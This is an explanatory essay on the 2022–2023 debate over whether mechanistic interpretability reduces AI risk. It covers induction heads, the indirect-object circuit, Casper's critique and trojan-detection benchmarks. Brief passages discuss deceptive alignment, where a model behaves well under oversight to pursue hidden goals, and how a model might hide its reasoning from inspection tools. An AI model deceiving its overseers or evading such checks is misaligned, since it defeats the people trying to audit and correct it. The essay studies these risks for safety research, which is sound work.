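# The 2022–2023 debate over whether interpretability research reduces AI risk

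## What interpretability researchers were doing in 2022 and why it was expected to reduce risk

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. In 2022 and 2023, researchers who worried about advanced AI argued, largely on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, over whether this work made an AI catastrophe less likely. Most of the argument was about mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a trained neural network into parts and algorithms a person can follow. Supporters hoped that developers who could read a model's internals would no longer have to trust its outward behaviour, which a capable model might fake. Critics doubted that the research would ever make this possible, and some feared it would help companies build more powerful models sooner.

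Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, but its makers don't know how the resulting system works. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared working this out to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. As a safety motive, they noted that people keep discovering capabilities in large models years after training, some of them harmful, and that a readable model might give earlier warning.

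The researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to set the work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier and were then losing credibility. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings of the term. The strictest requires evidence of cause and effect inside the network, while the loosest covers the whole field of interpretability.

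### The parts of a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, the activations change with every input. In an image classifier, a neuron's activation might be near zero for a photograph of a beach and high for a photograph of a dog.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (a fixed combination of neurons). Sometimes a single neuron is enough. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. To check this, they optimised images to excite such a neuron, and the resulting images showed curves. When they rotated a picture, one neuron's activation fell and that of the neuron tuned to the next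 angle rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

Researchers still dispute what counts as a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines it as a unit of representation that can't be broken down further, whether or not it matches a human concept. The definition matters for safety because researchers who look only for features they can name might miss important ones.

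A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one identifiable computation. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that detects cars through input weights that favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues stressed that anyone can test such a claim, because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

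Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships. They suspected that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

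A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. A researcher can test whether a language model represents grammatical number by collecting its activations on thousands of sentences and training a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe also recount that many early probes were badly designed and seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

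### How an induction head works

Language models brought a new component. A transformer, the standard architecture, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each. Attention heads move information between these lists. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, slightly simplified, a head adds the following to the list at position *i*:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

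Here xⱼ is the list at position *j*. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much information moves from position *j* to position *i*, and the matrices W_O W_V determine which information moves. The head computes Aᵢⱼ by matching a "query" from position *i* against a "key" from position *j*. For example, a previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on the position just before. In "the cat sat", it copies information about "cat" into the list for "sat".

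Now take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A model with an induction head will favour "sat" as the next word, by these steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head has marked the first "sat" as a word that follows "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the second "cat" and matches it against those marks. The best match is the first "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

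Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps yield "on", then "the", then "mat". For any tokens A and B, if B followed A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore identified the heads by running models on repeated strings of random tokens, where no memorised phrase could help. Heads in real models fit this description to varying degrees.

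The finding mattered because these heads seemed to explain in-context learning, the ability of language models to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability as the drop in prediction error between the 50th token and the 500th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the drop grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information), and induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, as the theory predicts, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. The team then removed the need for a second layer by altering the architecture so that each token's key could include the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too.

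The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's activity to see how its output changes. The study covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The largest models had up to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, which was already two years old. The team had no ablations for these largest models and described its evidence about them as mainly correlational.

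### The theories of impact

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps by which research should reduce risk. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected the theories in circulation in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which has 20 entries. He wrote it in one to three hours, but it became a common reference point for both critics and supporters.

Several entries concern auditing. A developer trains a model, searches its internals for signs of bad goals, and deploys it only if the search finds none. Such a search was most needed for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under oversight because doing so serves other goals it holds. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish this model from an honest one, since both pass. Nanda thought that catching deception was much easier than a full audit, and plausible even for someone who could inspect only random pieces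 of the model. In a related entry, the developer runs the check during training and can stop a bad run before spending much money on it.

Other entries are about prediction. If researchers knew how networks change as they grow, they could extrapolate from present systems to future ones and perhaps foresee sudden jumps in ability like those that accompanied induction heads. Real examples of failures that had so far been only theoretical would also help settle whether those failures occur. Finding that a seemingly aligned model was deceptive might persuade sceptics or even support a coordinated slowdown.

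Another group of proposals would use interpretability to improve the feedback that models receive in training. Graders could check whether a model reached its answers for the right reasons. More ambitiously, developers could put an interpretability tool into the loss function, the score that training minimises, to push the model away from bad internal reasoning.

The remaining large group of arguments holds that interpretability would reduce risk through its effects on the people and institutions around AI. Explaining why a model gave a misaligned answer would speed up other alignment research. Regulators could require audits once tools for them existed. Researchers used to understanding their models would also notice when they did not understand one. Nanda borrowed an analogy from Olah for this, in which someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to fear in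 a bigger one. A few entries fall outside these groups, such as "microscope AI", in which people would study what a trained system has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without deploying the system as an agent.

Auditing seems to have mattered most to researchers at the time, though the evidence is thin. A small discussion group rated the first 19 entries on the list, putting faster alignment research first, auditing for deception second and general auditing third. Regulation and cooperation between developers came last. Nanda described the scores as off the cuff. In early 2023, he said on AXRP, a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, that for reducing existential risk, working out whether a specific system is doing good or bad things mattered quite a bit more to him than answering general questions about deep learning. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who criticized the list in *Against Almost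 Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), also considered deceptive alignment the main focus of the research.

The group disagreed most substantively about when to use the tools. Nanda favoured auditing finished models and expected that training against a tool would break it. Without such training, he reasoned, a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look to someone inspecting its internals, so even a sophisticated deceiver would not know how to hide them. Others in the group thought hiding might be fairly easy, because a model could act on habits prepared earlier and have no deceptive thought at the moment of inspection. They preferred to use the tools during training. They argued that an advanced deceiver might fool the tool, but the model would have to be a clumsy deceiver earlier in training, when the tool could catch it. Much depends on how good the tools are. Conjecture's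 *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) warned that putting weak tools in the loss function could train networks to hide dangerous thoughts. Auditing is also limited, because a lab that shelves a dangerous model gains little if a competitor then releases a similar one.

Interpretability could be useful without succeeding completely. On the AXRP podcast, Nanda described several levels of success. At the lowest, a large team might spend two years looking for misalignment in one system, which he called "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". With more progress, a day's work might show whether a model was deceptive, and with still more, any alignment researcher could run automated checks.

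### The people involved

By November 2022, Conjecture counted at least five organisations working on mechanistic interpretability: Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Most of the work took place outside universities, and the teams were small. Thomas and Eli's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) put Anthropic at about 35 technical staff across all its projects.

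Olah led Anthropic's interpretability team, which extended to language models the work he and others had begun on image classifiers at OpenAI. Thomas admired the team but doubted its method, because he expected networks to become harder to interpret as they grew. He also wished Anthropic would publish less, because its interpretability findings could help people build stronger models.

Redwood Research, with 12 to 15 research staff, combined interpretability with adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail) and developed ways to test causal claims about networks. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who both worked there, were later prominent in the debate. Conjecture, a London company of about 20 people, expected powerful AI within roughly five to ten years and had a formal policy on withholding ideas that might speed it up. DeepMind had 20 to 25 people on its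 two alignment teams. Nanda left Anthropic, worked independently for a time, and joined DeepMind's language model interpretability team in early 2023. He also wrote guides and an open-source software library for newcomers, many of whom were also independent researchers.

Stephen Casper, the critic who did the most to open the debate, was a doctoral student at MIT. According to AXRP (2023), he worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on adversaries and interpretability in machine learning. An older academic field had studied the internals of language models since about 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that the newer community often reinvented its methods and rediscovered its findings.

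People on different sides of the debate still worked together. Nanda and Casper both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and many others.

### Chronology of the debate

- 11 March 2022: Nanda posts the list of theories of impact.
- September 2022: Anthropic publishes *Toy Models of Superposition*, which demonstrates superposition in small artificial networks.
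- 9 February 2023: Casper begins *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts arguing that the field has produced little that engineers can use.
- Spring 2023: Researchers argue over how much interpretability work to publish, given that it might speed up AI progress.
- May 2023: Olah publishes a note on what the research could achieve if it overcomes superposition.
- 17 August 2023: Segerie publishes a critique of nearly every entry on Nanda's list.
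- December 2023: Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris publish a dialogue on how useful mechanistic interpretability is.

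## The charge that the research produced few tools engineers could use

When Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* in February 2023, almost every plan for making AI safe included interpretability. One database listed 5,199 papers on the subject, yet engineers rarely used the resulting tools on real systems. Casper concluded that the research was "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", and admitted that he had worded this to provoke a response.

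Casper's argument starts from the purpose of interpretability tools. Developers usually judge a model by its score on a test set, but a test set can miss faults, and some faults may even raise the score, for example when the test data share a bias with the training data. Interpretability lets people look for problems that nobody thought to test for, which matters most where a failure would do great harm. Casper reasoned that a method is therefore good to the extent that it helps people find or fix such problems, and that it should be compared with every other method that could do the same job. He thought most interpretability research did badly by this standard, including the mechanistic work that the safety community favoured.

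In an interview with Filan, Casper gave three reasons for emphasizing practical tools. Powerful systems might arrive soon, leaving little time to turn basic findings into tools. Most interpretability research in AI safety was then aimed at basic understanding, and he wanted a more even mix. Practical tasks also show whether a field is making progress, while researchers who only explore may not learn for years whether their findings are useful.

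### Judging every method on the same scale

In *EIS II*, Casper compared the methods through a parable based on a real failure from 2015, when users found that Google's image software often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a skilled researcher traces the neurons and weights involved and publishes a detailed explanation with five kinds of evidence. Someone then edits the model based on the explanation, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. A second researcher, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few Black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly fixes the problem.

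Casper used the parable to argue that researchers shouldn't give a method extra credit for being difficult or for looking inside the model. He treated interpretability as interchangeable with test sets, adversarial examples and inspection of the training data, since all of them tell people something about a model. But he made up the parable's outcome, so it illustrates the principle without showing how often a simpler method works better. One reader pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was cruder than either method in the parable, because it stopped the software from labelling anything as a gorilla.

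Another reader objected that the principle would have ruled out electric cars, since early ones were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their theoretical promise, and people were right to judge them more leniently. This is a good objection to funding research based on present performance, but a weaker one to Casper's narrower claim that anyone who calls a tool useful now should compare it with the best alternative. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger says researchers are still often not eager to compare their methods with the strongest baselines when they try to control a model's behaviour.

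### Selected examples and weak tests

In the sixth post, Casper made four complaints about mechanistic interpretability, the first being that it relied on selected examples. He criticised *Feature Visualization* (2017) and *Zoom In*, two works led by Olah on image classifiers. Feature visualisation infers a neuron's role from images optimised to excite it. The 2017 article opened with images that are easy to describe, and Casper compared them with much less readable ones from a deep layer in OpenAI Microscope, a public collection. He had a related worry about the circuits in *Zoom In*. A large network contains so many possible combinations of neurons that a few will look like a sensible mechanism by chance, and the article did not correct for this.

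*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey published the previous July, gave these complaints broader support. It covered more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks. It called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and recommended that researchers also try their methods on neurons or tasks chosen at random or by someone who wants the method to fail. Casper was one of the survey's four authors, so it doesn't independently confirm his view, but it does show that he was not singling out the safety community.

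The survey's other main finding was that researchers often mistake a hypothesis for a conclusion. Casper gave the example of an imaginary neuron for which an image optimised to activate it looks like a dog. Calling it a dog neuron at this point is only a guess. If the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, that supports the guess, but only weakly, because the neuron could still be doing something more complicated. The evidence becomes useful to an engineer if removing the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and changes nothing else.

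To see how often researchers reached this level, Casper looked up every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, with "interpretability" in its title. He found four and judged that none tied its method to anything of practical value. Choosing papers by title kept him from selecting ones that were easy to criticize, though four papers are weak evidence about a field of thousands.

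Feature visualisation had done poorly in one comparison. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2020) in which people tried to predict how strongly a neuron would respond to new images. Photographs that excited the neuron helped them more than optimised images did. A commenter defended optimised images on the grounds that they can reveal when neurons that respond to similar photographs are responding to different features in them. Casper accepted that the two methods work well together, but thought that tests on real tasks would have made a stronger case than intuition.

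### Toy tasks and the indirect-object study

Casper also complained that researchers kept explaining how small models, or small parts of larger ones, do simple things. His examples included curve detection in an image classifier and modular addition in a small transformer, which Nanda studied in 2023. None of these tasks seemed especially important for safety, and he suspected that researchers had picked them because they would give good results. His deeper objection was that people use neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing an ordinary program. If a person can easily guess the algorithm, explaining the network is far easier than it would be in any case that matters.

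The most ambitious study on his list came from Redwood Research. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In 100,000 such sentences it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The team proposed that it works as follows:

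1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Different attention heads carry out these steps. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps a last group, the "name movers", from attending to John. The name movers attend to Mary instead and copy her name to the output.

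The team found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's signal at a time with the one it produces for a sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. This led them to 26 heads in seven groups. Two of the heads were induction heads, which here signalled that "John" was a repeated name and where it had first occurred, rather than predicting the word that had followed it before, as they usually do.

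A subnetwork may be able to do a task without being the part of the model that normally does it. Casper noted that other researchers had simply deleted every weight that didn't help with a task and been left with a subnetwork that could perform it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their circuit in three ways. They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. F(M) is the result for the whole model, and F(C) is the result when only the circuit C works normally and every other head gives its average output.

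*Faithfulness* requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the whole model's score, F(M). The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit C and the model M to score similarly when the same heads K are removed from both, so that |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every choice of K. This test catches backup mechanisms that the circuit leaves out. Random choices of K gave small gaps, but the circuit failed the test because a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score.

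*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter. Each one did, though some changed the score by only about 1%.

To the team's surprise, disabling all three main name movers reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads took over. The explanation also left out the MLPs, the layers between the attention layers. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

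Adding a third name shows how narrow the algorithm is. In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", no name occurs twice, so step 2 removes nobody and Charlie remains as good an answer as Alice or Bob, although he is giving the drink. If all three go to the store and Alice gives the drink, the algorithm removes Alice but can't choose between Bob and Charlie. The team's 15 sentence templates avoided both situations by using exactly two names and always repeating the giver's. The circuit explains only how the model finds the name that occurs once, which in those sentences is always the indirect object.

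Wang and colleagues tested for a related weakness, citing the argument by Räuker and colleagues that interpretability should be shown to be useful in applications. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the clause about the trip to the store and the clause in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and has no answer. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with under 1% for the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

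This result partly supports the explanation, since knowing about the duplicate check led the team to inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. But the model still ranked the right name higher in about 77% of cases, which the three steps can't explain. The team also conceded that someone could have found these inputs without knowing about the circuit.

Casper wrote that the papers he criticised gave no details of how they had selected their tasks. Wang and colleagues did give a reason, saying that their task is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". They therefore chose it partly because they expected to be able to explain it. That is sensible for a first attempt, but it partly supports Casper's criticism, because success on such a task is little evidence about behaviours that nobody can describe in advance. A brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model,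 suggested something more complicated, because some of the heads that most affected the output there did not attend to the two names.

The task remains popular. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it on the same small model, partly because the right answer is a single token and so is easy to score, and partly because the results can be compared with earlier work.

### Dependence on expert labour

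Even these simple explanations took experts a long time. Räuker and colleagues mention the "many hours of meticulous effort" behind studies such as Cammarata and colleagues' (2020) work on curve detectors. Räuker and colleagues wanted machines to produce explanations and people to screen them.

Casper divided the work into proposing an explanation and testing it. He told Filan that testing was tractable, and gave the example of causal scrubbing, a method popular at the time for checking how well a proposed mechanism matches a network's computation. He considered proposing the explanation much harder, and compared it to writing a program from a description of the task, from examples of inputs and outputs, or by translating from another programming language, all of which computer scientists have long found difficult. He thought researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing problems whose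 answers a person could guess.

Filan replied that interpretability researchers are better off than this comparison suggests, because they have all three kinds of information at once, including every weight in the network. Programmers also have tools such as type checkers, which catch certain errors without working out everything a program does. A similar tool for neural networks might flag suspicious parts without explaining the whole network. Toy problems could help by teaching researchers which kinds of structure make a network easier to explain. Casper called a partial checker probably one of the best ways forward, but knew of few examples.

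Casper went further in the sequence and argued that automating the search for explanations was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. A commenter thought this set the bar slightly too high, since human ideas are so useful. In the commenter's view, human labour only has to grow much more slowly than the network, for example by staying constant or rising with the logarithm of its size. A model with a trillion parameters would take a thousand times as much work as one with a billion if labour rose in proportion to size, but only a third more if it rose with the logarithm. The objection is sound, and it replaces an all-or-nothing demand for automation with something researchers can measure. But it describes a goal, and the studies Casper criticised had not shown that their methods could meet it.

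Language models can now do some of this work, but the field's favourite examples have become poor tests of their ability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including its main groups of heads and the positions of individual heads. GPT-5 refers to published accounts of the circuit, though it wrongly credits the original study to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be recalling published descriptions of it.

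### What counts as a useful result

Casper's last complaint was that mechanistic interpretability had produced no tools that could compete with other methods on practical problems. One of his examples was *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed a network's architecture to make its neurons easier to interpret. They judged the result by how easily people could form a hypothesis about what a neuron does. Casper objected that this test favors explanations that come to mind quickly, whether or not they are correct or useful.

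Casper proposed three ways in which a method could show its worth to an engineer:

- **Prediction:** it helps people foresee how a model will handle unusual inputs, for instance by finding inputs that make it fail or a hidden trigger that someone has planted.
- **Control:** it guides changes to the model that produce a chosen effect, such as removing a planted trigger.
- **Replacement:** it lets people discard a network that does something non-trivial and use a simpler, reverse-engineered system instead.

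He considered the list complete, because a person can work with a model's inputs, change the model, or get rid of it. He also helped build a benchmark for the first kind of result and set two challenges for the third.

The sequence then listed practical feats and asked readers how impressed they would be to hear that circuit researchers had just achieved them. Researchers using other interpretability methods had already done everything on the list. The survey by Räuker and colleagues describes many such achievements. Some researchers had matched neurons to human concepts and used the results to uncover biases or design inputs that fool a classifier. Others had edited a fact stored in a language model, or had estimated each neuron's importance and then removed or changed neurons to reduce bias or make the model more robust.

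In a later post, Casper gave a reading list of such work, which he called subjective and incomplete, and grouped it under prediction and control. He did not include a separate group for replacement, the goal closest to what mechanistic interpretability is meant to achieve.

These examples support the claim that circuit analysis lagged behind other methods in practical results in early 2023. They are weaker evidence against interpretability as a whole, because the successful methods also looked inside networks. The survey states that the field "produces few tools and insights that are useful in the real world", but it also reports that several techniques had proved useful for debugging.

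Critics were still making this charge in 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and note that Google DeepMind gave the work lower priority in March 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the field, reports that attempts to use maps of models' internal concepts for jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. By contrast, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that success stories are multiplying fast, though researchers in the field are still often dismissed. Sharkey and colleagues hold that researchers must solve many open problems before they can deliver many of the practical benefits.

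### Why the tools might have been missing

Casper called exploratory work necessary and said that engineers do it all the time, but he objected that it took up most of the effort and that researchers did not always present it as exploratory. He thought the studies of curve detectors and modular addition left little doubt about how those networks worked, and he praised the ablation tests in the indirect-object study, which he said came closest to practical use. He wrote that all the papers he criticised made a fairly compelling case for their explanations. Olah and Nanda both commented on the post before he published it, and Nanda corrected his reading of the induction heads paper.

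Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood, commented on Casper's sequence that a lack of useful tools could mean several things. Researchers might have a clear plan that depended on parts they had not yet built, in which case the lack was no cause for concern. They might have only a vague sense that this sort of work had to help. Or they might be doing it because it was interesting, prestigious or paid. Greenblatt thought the second case was very common among people working to reduce catastrophic risk. This worried him because nobody can tell whether work is on track without a plan, though he wasn't sure that it was a bad bet overall.

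He was in some ways more sceptical than Casper. He doubted that people in AI safety agreed on the value of mechanistic interpretability as widely as Casper had assumed, and thought it plausible that too much effort was already going into the field. He also hoped that Redwood would move towards either a well-argued plan or directly useful techniques.

When Casper asked for an example of a worked-out plan, Nanda suggested Anthropic's research on superposition, which he considered an important step towards understanding circuits in language models. Lawrence Chan, another commenter, agreed, saying that superposition almost entirely prevents researchers from treating features as directions in the usual way. Neither said what tool engineers would have once the problem of superposition was solved.

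## How usefulness was put to the test

Casper wanted researchers to show that their methods help with practical tasks, and in February 2023 he offered two ways to check. One was a benchmark that measured whether interpretability tools help people find a fault planted in a network. The other was a pair of puzzles in which mechanistic interpretability researchers had to work out the rule behind a small network's training data.

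### Planting a fault

An engineer who searches a real model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the tool is bad. If the tool does point to a fault, the engineer may not know whether the fault is real. Planting the fault removes both doubts, because the experimenter knows the answer:

1. Train the model to give a chosen wrong output whenever a chosen trigger appears. Such a fault is called a trojan or backdoor.
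2. Give people or programs a tool for studying the model, without telling them the trigger.
3. Count how often they identify it, and compare the result with guessing and with simpler methods.

A trojan resembles the faults that worry engineers most, because ordinary testing misses it. The model behaves normally on a test set that doesn't contain the trigger.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built the benchmark, which they first circulated as *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools*. They used ResNet50, a common image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and planted 12 trojans by training it further on data that included a few altered or relabelled images. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. There were four trojans of each kind:

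| Kind | Trigger | Example | How often the trojans worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An ordinary object in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers were meant to work on only one class of image. For instance, a green star made the model label a wallet as an orangutan, but the training data also included correctly labeled images of other things with the star. These triggers imitated real failures that depend on an unusual combination of features.

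### What the tools found

The team first tested 16 saliency methods under favorable conditions. The methods received images that already contained a trigger patch and only had to highlight it. The team scored each method by how closely its highlighting matched the patch's true position. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network. Most methods struggled to beat it. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes, did so consistently.

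The next experiment was closer to a real search for unknown faults, because the user needed no example of the trigger. It compared nine tools that create images from scratch to make the network give a chosen output. Seven came from earlier work, including four versions of feature visualisation, and the team developed the other two. For each trojan, each tool made 100 images aimed at the wrong output the trojan causes, such as "cicada", and the team kept the ten that best met the tool's own objective.

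A thousand people then tried to identify the triggers from these images. Nine groups of 100 each saw the images from a single tool, and a tenth group of 100 saw the images from all of them. Every question had eight possible answers, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. The group that saw images from all the tools did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool worked for the style trojans. The team also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but it did worse and was less consistent.

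For two versions of feature visualisation, Casper and colleagues picked the ten inner neurons that most increased the wrong output and made an image for each. These images helped people less than images made for the output neuron. The team suggested that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the images showed features unrelated to the trojan. The result bears directly on mechanistic research because it is evidence against judging a network's behaviour from a few of its neurons, though the experiment did not include a full circuit analysis.

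The most successful tools came from research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Casper had helped develop the best of the earlier tools, and both of the team's new tools were variants of it, so the benchmark's designers had a stake in the winners. However, they also opened the test to others. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry beat the 49% record. Two entries also identified all four additional secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

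Both of these entries compared the altered network with an unaltered one. An engineer looking for a fault that arose naturally in training would have no clean copy to compare it with. Again, no one identified the style trojans, perhaps because the tools can't show them or because people can't recognise them from pictures.

### The first puzzle

For the first puzzle, Casper took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and divided the images into two groups by a secret rule. He trained a small network to sort images into these groups, and it sorted about 96% of new images correctly. Researchers had to recover the rule and explain how the network applied it. As a hint, he gave them one image from the collection, a handwritten 1.

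Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn began work on both puzzles at a hackathon. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describe how they solved this one:

1. They examined the 200 neurons just before the output. Two numbers captured about 90% of the variation in the neurons' activity, and plotting these for every image produced a V. Group B was at the corner, and group A was spread along both arms.
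2. They optimised images to excite each neuron. Some neurons responded to a shape like a 1, and others to its negative, with light and dark reversed.
3. The hint picture turned out to lie at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay in the direction of the other. They concluded that group A contained images similar to either picture, while group B contained everything in between.

To make this exact, they gave each image the score *s* = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½), where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* in the image and cᵢ is its brightness in the hint. The image belongs to group B if *s* falls between two cut-offs and to group A otherwise. This rule gave the same answer as the network for 96.2% of images.

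Casper had actually used the total difference in brightness between each image and the hint, Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ|, and put images with a small or large total in group A. The two rules are almost the same. If every hint pixel is fully dark (0) or fully bright (1), then |xᵢ − cᵢ| = cᵢ − 2xᵢ(cᵢ − ½), so the total difference is a constant minus 2*s*.

The pair also tested the mechanism. They identified 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. Disabling the first set reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images resembling the 1 but barely affected it on images resembling the negative, and disabling the second set did the reverse. They also used causal scrubbing, which here meant replacing each neuron's activation with its value on another image that was equivalent under their explanation. After this, 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same. In *Takeaways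 from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

### The second puzzle

The second network was a transformer with one layer. It received two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper had computed the correct answers as follows:

1. Start with *z* = 0. Add 3 if x² < 200√y, and subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
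2. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide it by 8, and add the remainder minus 5 to *z*.
3. If y < 133 − x and *z* is below −3, add 5.5.
4. Answer 0 if *z* is negative and 1 otherwise.

On a grid of all 12,769 pairs, this rule makes irregular horizontal bars with some curved edges. After Casper trained the network on half the pairs, it answered 98.6% of the full set correctly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of the formula. They first fixed the network's attention weights at their average values, and it still gave the same answer 92.9% of the time. In this simplified version, each value of *x* and *y* adds a fixed amount to each of two totals:

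α = a₁(x) + a₂(y)  and  β = b₁(x) + b₂(y)

The network answers 1 if both totals pass their thresholds. The lists a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ contain learned numbers that follow no simple formula, so the network had mostly memorised the grid in compressed form. Causal scrubbing supported the last step. When the two researchers scrambled everything their explanation treated as irrelevant, the full network still answered 94.1% of input pairs correctly.

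They argued that nobody could read Casper's formula from the network, because the network had never learned it. They didn't consider this a failure, because they could say what most of the model was doing and did not expect the formula to improve their predictions of its behaviour. Casper agreed that this was not a failure of mechanistic interpretability in general, and declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk".

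Casper also expected very limited progress towards thorough explanations of realistic models on tasks that nobody had hand-picked. Nanda's study of modular addition had found a neat algorithm inside a small transformer, and Casper thought that such hand-picked cases had led people to expect one inside every network. If networks often just interpolate between examples, there may be no compact program to recover. He also became more doubtful about microscope AI, since even an excellent account of this network would not reveal the rule behind its data.

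The point about microscope AI follows from the result. The broader forecast needs much more support, because one tiny network trained on a deliberately awkward formula is weak evidence of what large models learn. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn seem to have had the better argument about auditing, since an auditor needs to know what the model does, whatever its trainer intended.

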